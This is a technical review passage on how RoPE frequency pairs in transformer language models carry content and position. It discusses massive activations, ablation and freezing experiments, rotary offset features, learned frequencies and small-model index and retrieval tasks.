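Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) came to the slow pairs indirectly in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, which studies dimensions where queries or keys are unusually large. A dimension counts as massive if its size, measured over the whole text, is more than five times the average for its head. Such dimensions occur at similar places in many heads. They appear in queries and keys but not in values, and only in models with RoPE.

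The paper's main text places them in the slow dimensions, but its appendix describes the same bands in Llama and Qwen as high-frequency. The appendix is probably wrong, because Barbero and colleagues found the longest vectors in slow pairs, and Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, independently reached the same result. In Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between 92% and 100% of the outlying key pairs, depending on the model and threshold, were too slow to complete a turn within the context length, compared with about 30% of all pairs.

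Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry of each query and key with the average over all entries. They did this only while the model read the prompt, because also doing it while the model wrote the answer would have damaged the answer's language too much. The table shows scores before and after the replacement.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
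| Passkey in up to 128 tokens | 100 → 9 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey in up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Is a film review positive? | 95.4 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Is a city in a given country? | 99.4 → 88.2 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about art | 93.5 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

The top four tasks depend on information in the prompt, and the bottom two depend on facts the model learned in training. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values help the model understand context and matter much less for stored knowledge.

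The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. The factual questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50. On the art questions, the disrupted models kept only a third to a half of their lead over guessing. The film reviews also have two possible answers, so scores of 2 to 11 mean the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. In one case, Llama only restated its instructions. The contextual tasks also have longer prompts, and the mathematics problems need several steps of reasoning, so a generally damaged model would do worse on them anyway. Llama's perplexity doubled on the mathematics problems and rose thirteenfold on the reviews.

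A better comparison keeps the type of question fixed. Jin and colleagues told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Given misleading statements like this, intact Llama and Qwen were right about half the time. The disrupted models did better, apparently because they ignored the statement and relied on what they had learned. General damage would not normally raise a score, so this is the paper's best evidence that disruption specifically weakens the use of context.

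They also compared methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Two methods that protect large values kept all scores high. A third method, which doesn't protect them, cut accuracy by about a quarter on mathematics but not on facts. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker support.

Their control is too easy to pass. It replaces up to 20 of the smallest entries, which would make little difference in almost any model because small entries add little to the logit. A matched set of fast pairs, as described earlier, would be a stronger control.

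The collapse could also come from losing an attention sink. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives most of a head's attention when nothing else is relevant. In one head of Phi-1, Jonasson found a slow pair whose average query scores negatively with nearly every key. Of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break scored positively, and they received a large share of the attention. Without that pair's large values, the head would spread its attention over ordinary tokens and mix irrelevant content into the result. This would explain why the passkey test fails even within 128 tokens, where pairs of moderate speed could still have matched the passkey. Lost sinks are a less likely explanation for Bayram's results, because OLMo's recall survived when unrelated heads in the same layers lost their slow dimensions, and those heads presumably use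 sinks too. Losing sinks in the retrieval heads themselves could still matter.

### Large weights and large activations

Jin and colleagues found that disrupting the largest query and key values ruins performance on the passkey test. This seems to conflict with one of Bayram's controls, in which zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest norm in OLMo's retrieval heads changed nothing. Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on a dimension's frequency, not on how strongly the head uses it.

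Jin and colleagues measure activations, the values in a query or key when the model reads a text. Bayram instead sums the absolute values of the weights that produce each query dimension, without running the model on any text. A query entry is the dot product of those weights with the token's vector, plus a constant in some models, so it also depends on how closely the weights and the token's vector match in direction.

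Suppose a token's vector is (3, −3, 3, −3). Weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a total size of 4 but give an entry of 0, while weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) have a total size of only 2 and give an entry of 6. Cheng and colleagues found that token vectors in the first layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B share a large common component, so moderate weights that line up with it produce a large entry for every token.

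Chiang and Yogatama give evidence that weight size is a poor guide to importance. For each head, they trained a list $u$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each dimension of the query $q$, to minimise

$$\lVert \text{Attn}(q) - \text{Attn}(q \odot u) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{128}\sum_j u_j.$$

Here $q \odot u$ is the query with each dimension multiplied by its number in $u$, called its utility. The first part keeps the head's output the same, and the second pushes every utility towards zero, so only dimensions that affect the output keep a high utility. Zeroing every dimension with a utility below 0.5, in all heads, changed accuracy on the 20-document task by less than 1.5 points in each model. Yet across heads, the utility of the last dimensions correlated with the size of their query weights at only 0.44 in Llama, 0.26 in OLMo and 0.10 in Qwen.

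Bayram's comparison of whole heads is just as inconclusive about weights. Retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads in OLMo but smaller ones in Qwen, and there is no reliable difference in either Llama model. The 16 dimensions with the largest weights may also come from 16 different pairs, in which case zeroing them would leave half of each pair in place, whereas zeroing the 16 slowest always removes eight whole pairs.

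The null result shows that large query weights don't identify the dimensions that retrieval needs. Large activations could still matter, but most slow pairs have them, so their effect is hard to distinguish from that of low speed. Separating the two would take two more ablations in the same retrieval heads, one of slow pairs with small queries and keys and one of faster pairs with large queries and keys.

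## Do slow pairs carry position as well as content?

Zeroing slow pairs damages retrieval, but the damage could come from losing either a content match or a score that changes gradually with distance. In a toy experiment by Chiang and Yogatama, removing the last few dimensions of models trained with RoPE raised the loss sharply, while removing the first few hardly mattered. Models trained without RoPE showed no such difference. So rotation affects which dimensions a model uses, but the comparison doesn't show whether it uses them for content, position or both.

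In OLMo-2 7B, zeroing the 16 slowest pairs in retrieval heads cut recall to 17.5%. Those pairs turn at most 0.22 radians (12 degrees) over the 4,096 tokens of the test, but even a small turn can change attention scores if the vectors being rotated are long enough, so the loss of positional information could still explain the drop.

### Amplitude times angle

As before, let $A$ be a pair's amplitude, which depends on the lengths of its query and key arrows. If the pair turns by an angle $\delta$ between a nearby key and a distant one, and the two keys are otherwise identical, the distant key's term is lower by

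$$A\cos\varphi - A\cos(\varphi+\delta) \;\approx\; A\,\delta\,\sin\varphi \quad\text{for small } \delta.$$

If the arrows start aligned, $\sin\varphi$ is zero and a small turn barely lowers the attention score. If they start a quarter turn apart, the score drops by $A\sin\delta$. With $A = 50$ and a turn of 0.22 radians, the drop is 1.2 in the first case and 10.9 in the second. A drop of 10.9 divides the key's attention weight by more than 50,000.

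An amplitude of 50 is high, though, as the vectors that Barbero and colleagues print for the slow pair in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head give an amplitude of 8.8 for ordinary tokens. The table shows the drop in the logit for both amplitudes. The three turns are those of the fastest slow pair that Bayram zeroed in each of the runs with 16, 32 and 48 dimensions.

| Turn in radians | A = 50, aligned | A = 50, quarter turn apart | A = 8.8, aligned | A = 8.8, quarter turn apart |
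|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0.22 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 27 | 45 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

The fastest of the 16 pairs turned only about 0.11 radians between Bayram's needle and the question. To change the needle's logit by 5 through rotation, that pair would need an amplitude of about 45. Several pairs could contribute to the change, but the others turn even less. Position could therefore explain the OLMo result, but only if the amplitudes were unusually large.

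### A slow pair that does both

The apostrophe head's slow pair separates the marker that opens every text from ordinary tokens, which is a content distinction, but it also distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another by their distance.

For ordinary tokens, the query and key start 127 degrees apart. Rotation first moves them further apart, until they point in opposite directions at about 4,500 tokens, and then brings them back together. An ordinary token's term is −5.3 when it is next to the query, −8.8 at 4,500 tokens and −6.6 at 8,000. The difference of 3.5 between the first two gives the adjacent token about 32 times the weight of the one at 4,500 tokens. The marker's term stays between 1.3 and 2.1 throughout.

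This slow drift helps the head attend to the marker. Suppose the query is 4,000 tokens into a text and the head has only this pair. With rotation, the marker gets about 68% of the attention. If the pair were frozen, every ordinary token would score as high as an adjacent one, and there are so many ordinary tokens that the marker's share would fall to about 20%. The pair therefore carries both content and position, and the attention pattern depends on both.

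### Freezing the slow pairs

Freezing removes only the positional signal, so it can show whether a model needs the slow rotation. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka and colleagues froze the slowest tenth, quarter or half of the pairs in every head of several trained models, without retraining them, and measured perplexity on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. The number in brackets is how far the fastest frozen pair rotates over that length, in radians.

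| Model | Average place of longest pair | Intact | Slowest tenth frozen | Slowest quarter frozen | Slowest half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 117 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 (1.0) | 81.66 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 (1.1) | over 100 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.03) | 2.29 (0.22) | 84.50 (5.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 (0.02) | 6.22 (0.13) | 7.46 (4.1) |
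| Phi-3 Small | 37 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.11 (0.02) | 46.36 (0.13) | over 100 (4.1) |

In Gemma and Llama 2, the slowest tenth includes pairs that turn by about a radian, yet freezing it raises perplexity by only 7% in Gemma and 2% in Llama 2. In Llama 3, freezing the slowest quarter leaves perplexity unchanged to two decimal places. If those pairs had shifted many logits by 11 through a turn of 0.22 radians, as in the example with $A = 50$, perplexity would almost certainly have changed. But perplexity depends mostly on nearby words, so a small loss of long-range positional information could have little effect on it.

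Perplexity rises steeply in most models once the frozen range extends well beyond the longest pairs. In Qwen3, freezing the slowest quarter does no harm, even though that quarter includes the average place of the model's longest pair. However, the test used 4,096 tokens, about a tenth of Qwen3's training length of roughly 40,000. Over 4,096 tokens, that pair turns only 0.07 radians, so freezing it removes little rotation.

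Phi-3's result is harder to explain. Its seven slowest pairs turn at most 0.02 radians, so freezing them changes each pair's term by at most 2% of its amplitude, yet perplexity rises sixteenfold. Freezing nine more pairs, some of which turn seven times as far, barely raises it further. Oka and colleagues suggest that Phi-3 depends more on its slow positional signals because it uses sparse attention, in which each head sees only some of the earlier tokens. An error in how the modified code handled this model would explain the pattern better.

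Oka and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with various bases and training lengths. In the model with a base of 10,000 and a training length of 1,024, the slowest quarter of pairs turns by up to one radian over the training length. Freezing these pairs left perplexity at 19.53. Freezing the slowest half, which includes pairs that turn by up to 10 radians, raised it to 21.41. So the small effect of freezing the slowest pairs is not just a result of their hardly moving.

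Freezing a pair could have little effect because the model doesn't use the pair at all, and zeroing it tests this. Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to having been tested both ways. When Chiang and Yogatama zeroed the last 32 dimensions in its retrieval heads, accuracy on the 20-document task fell from 54% to 15%. When Oka and colleagues froze the slowest 16 pairs in all its heads, perplexity stayed at 2.29. Assuming that Chiang and Yogatama sorted the dimensions by speed, these are the same pairs, and the model needs them but hardly needs their rotation, as one would expect if they carry content. However, the two experiments used different versions of the model and different tasks, and nobody has measured the model's retrieval with these pairs frozen.

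### Why are the longest pairs not the slowest?

In Llama 3 8B, a head's longest pair is on average pair 43, even though 20 pairs are slower. If long arrows served only to match content, we might expect them in the very slowest pairs, where rotation interferes least. Moderate rotation may therefore have some benefit.

In Oka and colleagues' small models, this high-norm band is absent after the first of 205 passes through the training data, visible after the sixth, and stays in the same place from then on. With a base of 10,000, the band sits at slower pairs in models trained on longer texts. Its average location is pair 30 for a training length of 512 tokens, pair 46 for 1,024 and pair 52 for 2,048.

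To explain where the band forms, Oka and colleagues ask which frequency makes the cosine vary most over the training length $L$. Let $x = \omega L$ be the pair's total turn over that length. If all distances up to $L$ are equally likely, the variance of the cosine is

$$V(x) = \frac12 + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \left(\frac{\sin x}{x}\right)^2.$$

The variance of the cosine is close to zero for a very slow pair, because the cosine hardly changes. It reaches its maximum of 0.540 when the pair rotates through $x \approx 3.66$ radians, a little over half a turn, and approaches 0.5 for a very fast pair. This explains well why the slowest pairs would carry little positional signal, but the variance in the band is at most 8% higher than in the fast pairs.

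The prediction is also less accurate for speed than for place. Oka and colleagues report that the measured place is about 1.1 times the predicted one in the five large models. But speed changes exponentially from pair to pair, so a small difference in place can mean a large difference in speed. In Llama 3, the predicted place is pair 38 and the measured one is pair 43, which turns about a third as fast. In Qwen3, the measured pair turns less than a fifth as fast as the predicted one. Over the training length, the measured bands in the five models turn by about 0.7 to 3 radians, rather than the predicted 3.66.

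For the small models, Oka and colleagues check the formula only where the base equals the training length, and it works well there. It fails for small models with large bases. With a base of 1,000,000 and a training length of 2,048, the formula gives pair 29, but the measured average is 12. Averaging may explain part of the gap. If some heads have their longest arrows in fast pairs and others in slow ones, the average falls in between, where there may be no band in any head.

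The derivation assumes that the band is useful because its score varies with position. But the heads Oka and colleagues chose for their maps had semantic-looking attention patterns, and they found bands even in Llama 4's NoPE layers, which apply no rotation. Training length evidently influences which pairs have large norms, but that alone doesn't make those pairs positional. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* gives its own data-based rule, in which the best frequency is inversely proportional to the range of the dependencies between words.

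### Rotary offset features

Jonasson describes more specifically what slow pairs with long arrows do. Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if the term calculated from the head's average query and average key in that pair is lower at every other distance within the context length than at distance zero. Such a pair lowers the score of distant tokens relative to the current one.

The definition limits the pair's speed. After a full turn, the term returns to its starting value, so a full turn must take longer than the context length $p_{\max}$:

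$$\omega < \frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}}.$$

It also limits the starting angle. If $\varphi$ is between 0 and π, the term falls until the arrows point in opposite directions, then rises and regains its starting value after a turn of $2\pi - 2\varphi$. The turn over the whole context, $\omega p_{\max}$, must be smaller than this, so

$$0 < \varphi < \pi - \frac{\omega\,p_{\max}}{2}.$$

Jonasson measures the angle in the opposite direction, so the bound looks different in the paper.

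On average, only about 35% of possible angles meet the second condition. Yet in Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 66% to 100% of the outlying key pairs meet both conditions, depending on the model and on how long an arrow must be to count as an outlier. Relaxing the angle bound by 0.1 radians changes the range to 84% to 100%. Phi-1, which has 16 rotary pairs per head and a context of 2,048 tokens, also has a break at the predicted speed. The longest arrows are much longer in pair 11, which makes just over half a turn over the context, than in pair 10, which makes slightly more than a full turn.

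One head in Phi-1 uses a slow pair alongside several faster ones to attend to the last few tokens. As in a previous-token head, the faster pairs come back into phase at some larger distances and create false peaks in the scores. The slow pair, pair 12, turns about two radians over the context and suppresses these peaks. When Jonasson left it out of the calculation, the curve of scores over the first 50 tokens kept its shape and only moved up, which does not change the softmax weights of those tokens relative to each other. Further away, some tokens scored almost as high as the nearest ones. A slow pair can therefore support local positional attention, which the hypothesis attributes only to fast pairs. However, Jonasson calculated this from average vectors and did not remove the pair from the running model.

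Pair 12 is also the slow pair that selects this head's attention sinks. Like Gemma's apostrophe head, this head uses one slow pair to separate both special tokens from ordinary ones and near tokens from distant ones.

The angles could also cluster near Jonasson's bound because angles there are best for separating content in a pair that rotates. Gemma's slow pair, for example, starts at 2.22 radians, just inside its bound of 2.32. At exactly $\varphi = \pi - \omega p_{\max}/2$, the term has the same value at the start and end of the context, and its average over the context is as low as possible. Training would therefore favour this angle even if the pair's only job were to keep ordinary tokens well below a sink at every distance. The lower scores at middle distances could then be a by-product of separating content.

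### Long-range "positional heads"

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, argue that slow pairs represent long distances. For each token, they take the 100 tokens a head attends to most and calculate every pair's term. They then average the pairs' indices, giving more weight to pairs with larger terms. This average, which they call the dominant dimension, is high when slow pairs contribute most. In some heads, it changes steadily with distance. Hong and colleagues call these "positional heads", although they are very different from the previous-token heads discussed earlier.

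They ranked the heads by this correlation and switched off the top 5% or 10%, or the same number of random heads. The models were versions of Llama 2 7B extended to longer texts. Self-Extend maps large distances onto distances that occurred in training, and CLEX learns to adjust the frequencies as the text grows. The table shows scores on two tests that require combining facts from several documents.

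| Extension method and test | Text length in tokens | Intact | Random 5% off | Top 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Extend, HotpotQA | up to 4,000 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Self-Extend, HotpotQA | over 8,000 | 40.2 | 37.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-Extend, 2WikiMQA | up to 4,000 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 29.2 |
| Self-Extend, 2WikiMQA | over 8,000 | 28.1 | 22.1 | 6.5 |
| CLEX, HotpotQA | over 8,000 | 28.0 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
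| CLEX, 2WikiMQA | over 8,000 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

The selected heads are clearly important for these long texts with Self-Extend, but with CLEX, switching them off lowers the score no more than switching off random heads. The Self-Extend result is also weaker on Qasper, a test with questions about scientific papers. On the longest Qasper texts, switching off a random 5% of heads lowers the score from 21.4 to 5.3, and switching off the top 5% lowers it only slightly more, to 4.6.

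Hong and colleagues removed whole heads, so even a large effect is weak evidence about what slow pairs do. As a control, they repeated the correlation analysis on Llama without rotation, and the plot looked much the same for distances below the training length of 4,096 tokens. Rotation therefore can't be causing the correlation at those distances. The correlation more likely arises because distant tokens get high attention mainly when their content matches in the slow pairs. If so, many of these "positional heads" may be matching content over long distances.

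### Letting the model choose its frequencies

Ordinary RoPE fixes the rotation speeds, but Karypis and colleagues let training adjust them. Their method, LeRoPE, starts with the usual frequencies at base 10,000 and multiplies each by a learned number shared across all heads and layers. They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and 32 pairs per head, mostly on texts of 2,048 tokens.

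The fastest pairs kept nearly their original speeds. Pairs in the middle slowed down, and the slowest almost stopped. In models trained on longer texts, this slowing began at a slower pair. Training reduced the slow pairs' rotation, even though speeding them up would have given them a clearer positional signal.

In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, pair 17 kept rotating instead of stopping like the others. Its wavelength rose from 838 tokens to 4,170 and stayed there. Karypis and colleagues list the wavelength of the dominant pair for six models, with training lengths of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and all six had a pair of this kind. They put its wavelength at about 2.2 times the training length, with individual values from 2.0 to 2.3. The pair therefore turns 2.7 to 3.1 radians over the training length, or just under half a turn. In models trained on Python code, the ratio was 2.6 at the shortest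 training length and 2.0 at the longest, so the data also seem to have some influence.

On average, this pair adds almost nothing to the logit of a token that is adjacent or 2,048 back, and it lowers the logit most for a token about 1,000 back. This is roughly the curve $-A\sin(\omega r)$, which occurs when the arrows start a quarter turn apart. It also fits Jonasson's definition of a rotary offset feature.

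When Karypis and colleagues zeroed one pair at a time, removing pair 17 raised the loss by 0.762 nats, which more than doubles perplexity. Removing pair 26, the next most damaging, raised it by only 0.069 nats.

The average curve can't establish that pair 17 is purely positional, because averaging over tokens hides any differences between them. A test on longer texts is more direct. Beyond the training length, the pair's contribution becomes positive and raises the scores of distant tokens, and perplexity climbs steeply. Slowing only this pair prevented the steep rise. This adjustment changes the pair's rotation but not the query and key vectors being rotated, so the model must depend on how the pair rotates.

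Training had almost stopped the rotation of the slowest pairs, including pair 26. Pair 26 therefore has hardly any positional signal to lose, yet zeroing it still does some damage, which must come almost entirely from lost content. The damage is small, perhaps because other slow pairs can make up for the loss.

Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no dominant pair. Their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several pairs. LeRoPE therefore shows which speeds training produces when they are learned, and a model with fixed speeds may distribute position and content across its pairs differently. The learned speeds seem to be stable, since they were very similar across three random seeds. The practical benefit is modest, as ordinary RoPE needs 3.4% more computation to match LeRoPE's loss at the largest size.

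### Why a rotating pair eventually loses a match

The slowest pairs may have stopped rotating in LeRoPE because any rotation eventually spoils a content match. In Theorem 6.1, Barbero and colleagues prove a version of this for a head with a single rotary pair that should attend to a particular target token wherever it appears. In a long enough text, no such head can give the target nearly all the attention at every position.

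The proof relies on two facts. A key can get more than half of the attention only if it has the highest logit, and the pair's rotation angle comes arbitrarily close to every possible angle as the distance grows. One can therefore move the target to a distance where its term is negative. If the target still has the highest logit, one can move another token to a distance where that token's term is positive. The target then gets at most half of the attention. A NoPE head avoids this problem because its scores don't change when tokens move.

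Like the earlier proof about NoPE heads, this one applies only to the first layer. It also covers only one pair, although a similar limit applies to several pairs, because each cosine averages zero over very long distances and their weighted sum therefore cannot stay positive indefinitely.

The problem appears sooner for faster pairs. If a query and key start out aligned, their term reaches zero after a quarter of a wavelength. For the slowest pair in Llama 3 8B, that takes about 640,000 tokens, far more than the model's training length of 8,192. For the slow pair in Gemma's apostrophe head, the opening marker's term would turn negative at about 11,300 tokens, and the term of ordinary tokens would turn positive at about 12,100. The rotation helps this head within its 8,000-token context, but these sign changes would make it fail not far beyond that.

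### Three ranges instead of two

These results suggest dividing the pairs into three groups by how far they turn over the training length. The fastest pairs would handle local patterns. An intermediate band, which turns by roughly one to three radians, would provide a gradual positional signal over long distances. The slowest pairs would carry almost only content.

The evidence that pairs carry mainly content is strongest for the slowest group. Their slow rotation gives them little positional signal unless their vectors are very long, freezing that rotation does almost no harm in most models, and LeRoPE nearly stops it. This division puts the 16 slowest pairs in OLMo-2 7B in the content group, so recall probably fell when Bayram zeroed them because the model lost content matching.

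The evidence that the intermediate band is positional is weaker. LeRoPE has a clear example, but its frequencies are learned. In ordinary models, the bands rotate by similar amounts over the training length, and Jonasson's analysis gives them a plausible positional role. But Gemma's apostrophe head and Phi-1 both use a pair in this range to distinguish special tokens as well as distances, so these pairs are only partly positional.

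The division also leaves a wide gap between the fastest pairs and the intermediate band. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate band would cover roughly pairs 39 to 46. The pairs below 39 have wavelengths from six tokens to more than 10,000, and only the first few are fast enough to pick out the previous token.

A direct test would zero and freeze only the intermediate pairs in retrieval heads, on texts as long as those in training. In OLMo-2 7B, these would be roughly pairs 35 to 42. Bayram's ablations included them only in the runs with 48 and 64 dimensions, which also removed every slower pair.

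## What decides which frequencies a model uses for a task?

In a large language model, training determines both what a head does and which frequencies it uses, so there is usually more than one explanation for a low-frequency pair of dimensions with large query and key components. In a small model, the experimenter can set the task, the frequencies or both.

### One head and one frequency

Urrutia and colleagues, who defined positional and symbolic attention by shuffling keys, also trained models with one layer, one head and one rotary pair. In their index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number j, and the model must output the symbol at position j. In their retrieval task, each entry is a symbol with a number attached, such as a3, b7, c2. The list ends with a bare symbol, such as b, and the model must return the matching entry, b7.

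They prove that a head that acts symbolically can't solve the index task, because shuffling the list changes the right answer but not the head's output. A head that acts positionally can't solve the retrieval task, because if b7 trades places with another entry, the head still attends to b7's old position. The second proof assumes that the model outputs whichever entry gets the most attention. Urrutia and colleagues give an artificial example in which layers after the head let the model solve the retrieval task anyway.

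The right kind of head can solve either task. For retrieval, each symbol gets its own direction and the pair doesn't rotate. For the index task, all keys point the same way, and the number j sets the query's direction so that it lines up with the key at position j. The key at position $i$ then scores

$$A\cos(\omega(j-i)).$$

This is the construction for previous-token heads, except that the query determines the distance. It works only for lists of one fixed length, because RoPE encodes distance from the query, not from the start of the text.

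The list had 32 entries, made from 16 symbols and 32 numbers. Urrutia and colleagues trained separate models at ten rotation speeds, from zero to 0.19 radians per token (one full turn over the input). Models with faster pairs learned the index task while those with slower pairs did poorly, and the pattern was reversed on the retrieval task. The models differed only in speed, so these results are causal evidence, unlike the scores from trained language models.

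Even the fastest of these "fast" pairs needs 33 tokens for a full turn, which would make it about pair 8 of 64 in Llama 3 8B. The slowest pair that rotates at all would be about pair 34.

### Long-range indexing needs slow pairs

If the pair makes more than one turn over the list, attention can peak in several places. The $n$ positions fit within a single turn only if the frequency is at most $2\pi/n$. Positional attention over a long range therefore needs a slow pair, which would be classed as semantic under the simple version of the hypothesis.

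The table shows this calculation for 8 and 1,000 positions. The last column gives the amplitude at which the requested position gets half the attention, ignoring the query token.

| Positions | Fastest speed within one turn | Lead over the next position when A = 1 | A needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.79 radians (45°) | 0.29 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 radians (0.36°) | 0.00002 | about 40,000 |

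An amplitude of 40,000 is hundreds of times larger than any measured in Gemma 7B's previous-token head. With a more realistic amplitude of 50, the slow pair would put about two thirds of its attention within 23 tokens of the requested position. This is enough to locate the right region, but selecting the exact token also requires faster pairs.

Some speeds above the limit of $2\pi/n$ also work. With eight positions, a pair that makes three eighths of a turn per token passes through the same eight directions in a different order, and its lead is also 0.29. But such a speed has to suit the length of the list exactly, and RoPE's speeds are fixed in advance. No choice of speed avoids the loss of resolution. Among any $n$ directions on a circle, two are at most $2\pi/n$ apart, so for some requested position the lead is at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$ when $A = 1$.

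The experiment did not test the upper limit either, since its fastest pair made exactly one turn. Every failure on the index task came from a pair that rotated too slowly.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models, with one head per layer and a choice of frequencies, to follow a chain of up to four steps. Each step was given either as a number of places to go back or as a letter identifying an earlier entry. In the second layer, the average frequency, weighted by use, was about 0.8 radians per token for numbers and 0.0027 for letters. At 0.8 radians per token, a pair makes about two full turns over the 16-token training inputs, so either the steps were short or other pairs ruled out the false peaks that appear one full turn away from the correct distance.

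The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model barely generalized to longer inputs. This agrees with the theory, whose constructions allow a lead of at most 0.13 for letters and 0.002 for numbers at 100 tokens.

They also gave one-step versions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without reasoning. On inputs of 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% with numbers and above 65% with letters. These results only weakly support an explanation based on rotation, because the companies have not published how these models encode position, and language models may count poorly for other reasons.

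### Which positions fail?

When the pair is too slow for the index task, Urrutia and colleagues find that accuracy is lowest for answers in the middle of the list. A slow pair gives the requested position's neighbours nearly the same score, and a position in the middle has neighbours on both sides, while one at the end has them on only one. If each adjacent token gets 60% of the target's weight, the cosine gives tokens two and three positions away about 13% and 1% of it. The target then gets 57% of the attention at the end of the list and 40% in the middle.

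Retrieval with a pair that rotates too fast shows the opposite pattern, with accuracy lowest at the two ends of the input. The query has one direction for each symbol, but the matching key's direction depends on its position, so the best compromise is for the query to line up with a key in the middle. In the simplified case that Urrutia and colleagues analyse, the pair makes half a turn over the input and the matching key's score is $\sin(\pi j/n)$, which is 1 in the middle and close to 0 at either end.

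They compare the index pattern to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. The comparison is doubtful because finding a fact that answers a question is a retrieval task, and the small model does best at retrieval when the target is in the middle. The index pattern could explain the problem only if language models located the relevant passage by its position.

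### Partial induction

In the partial-induction task, the queried symbol appears at least twice with different numbers, and the model must return the last occurrence. For the sequence a3, b7, a5 and the query a, the answer is a5. The attention head must use content to find the two entries for a and position to choose the later one.

Urrutia and colleagues solve this with two pairs. A frozen pair matches the symbol, and a rotating pair adds $\cos(\omega r)$, which gives recent entries higher scores. The rotating pair must be slow enough not to override the match. With 16 symbols spaced evenly around a circle, the frozen pair gives the correct symbol a score of 1 and the nearest wrong symbol a score of 0.92.

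| Speed of rotating pair | Right symbol, 32 tokens back | Nearest rival, 1 token back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 | 0.92 + 1.00 = 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 1.00 = 0.00 | 0.92 + 1.00 = 1.92 |

Models trained with one pair failed, while those with a frozen pair and a rotating pair succeeded unless the rotating pair was too fast. The useful positional signal here therefore comes from a slow pair.

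The theorem proves less than the experiment suggests. It shows only that the head can't be purely positional or purely symbolic. A single rotating pair is usually neither, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. If one pair turned by less than 11 degrees over the whole list, the right symbol would always outscore the others, but its nearer copy would score only slightly higher than the farther one. With two pairs, training can adjust the strength of the match and the preference for recent entries separately, which is probably why the second pair helps.

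### When distance carries no information

Chiang and Yogatama built their small model to do only retrieval, without text. It directly learns 1,000 sets of vectors, each with a query, a key and a value. In each trial, 128 of the key-value pairs are present, at positions up to 2,048, and the head must use a query to recover the matching value. Only the model trained with rotation relied mainly on its last dimensions.

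The geometry nearly guarantees this result. Suppose a match can occur with equal probability at any distance up to $L$, and the query is aimed at the middle of that range. If $x = \omega L$ is the pair's total turn, the share of the match that remains on average is

$$\frac{\sin(x/2)}{x/2}.$$

With a base of 10,000 and $L = 2{,}048$, the absolute value of this share is under 1% for pair 16, about 7% for pair 32, 83% for pair 48 and nearly 100% for pair 63. If the matches were at most ten tokens away, pair 16 would keep 96%.

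The task doesn't require the model to use position, so it can't show what fast pairs are useful for. It also supplies each key and its value together. In ordinary text, they may be separate tokens, such as a name and the age that follows it, and the model must first connect them.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* therefore makes a seemingly opposite prediction. If each value directly follows its key, the task should encourage fast pairs regardless of the number of entries, because the only positional relation is one token long. Both accounts can be right because they concern different operations. An early head can use fast pairs to connect the value to its key, and a later head can use slow pairs to match the query, which is similar to how induction heads divide the work.

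### Range against resolution

That paper also offers a general rule for how the data determine the speeds. It measures how well a pair separates a token at distance $r$ from one at distance zero by the contrast

$$1-\cos(\omega r).$$

The contrast rises with distance until the pair has made half a turn, at $r = \pi/\omega$. This distance is the pair's range. Its resolution is the smallest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the pair's frequency increases both distances by the same factor, so the pair covers a longer range but distinguishes nearby positions less well. With a threshold of 0.1, a pair rotating at 0.1 radians per token has a range of about 31 tokens and a resolution of about 4.5 tokens. At 0.001 radians per token, the range is about 3,100 tokens and the resolution is about 450.

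Let $W$ be the greatest distance at which a task's relevant information lies. If a pair's range must cover $W$, the speed with the highest average contrast is

$$\omega = \frac{\pi}{W}.$$

For every distance up to $W$, the contrast increases with the speed $\omega$ as long as $\omega W$ is below π, so the highest permitted speed is best.

The constant depends on the choice to stay within half a turn. If the information is spread evenly from 0 to $W$, the average contrast is $1 - \sin(\omega W)/(\omega W)$, which peaks at about $\omega = 4.5/W$ without that requirement. The proportionality to $1/W$ is more robust, because stretching all distances by some factor divides the best speed by the same factor.

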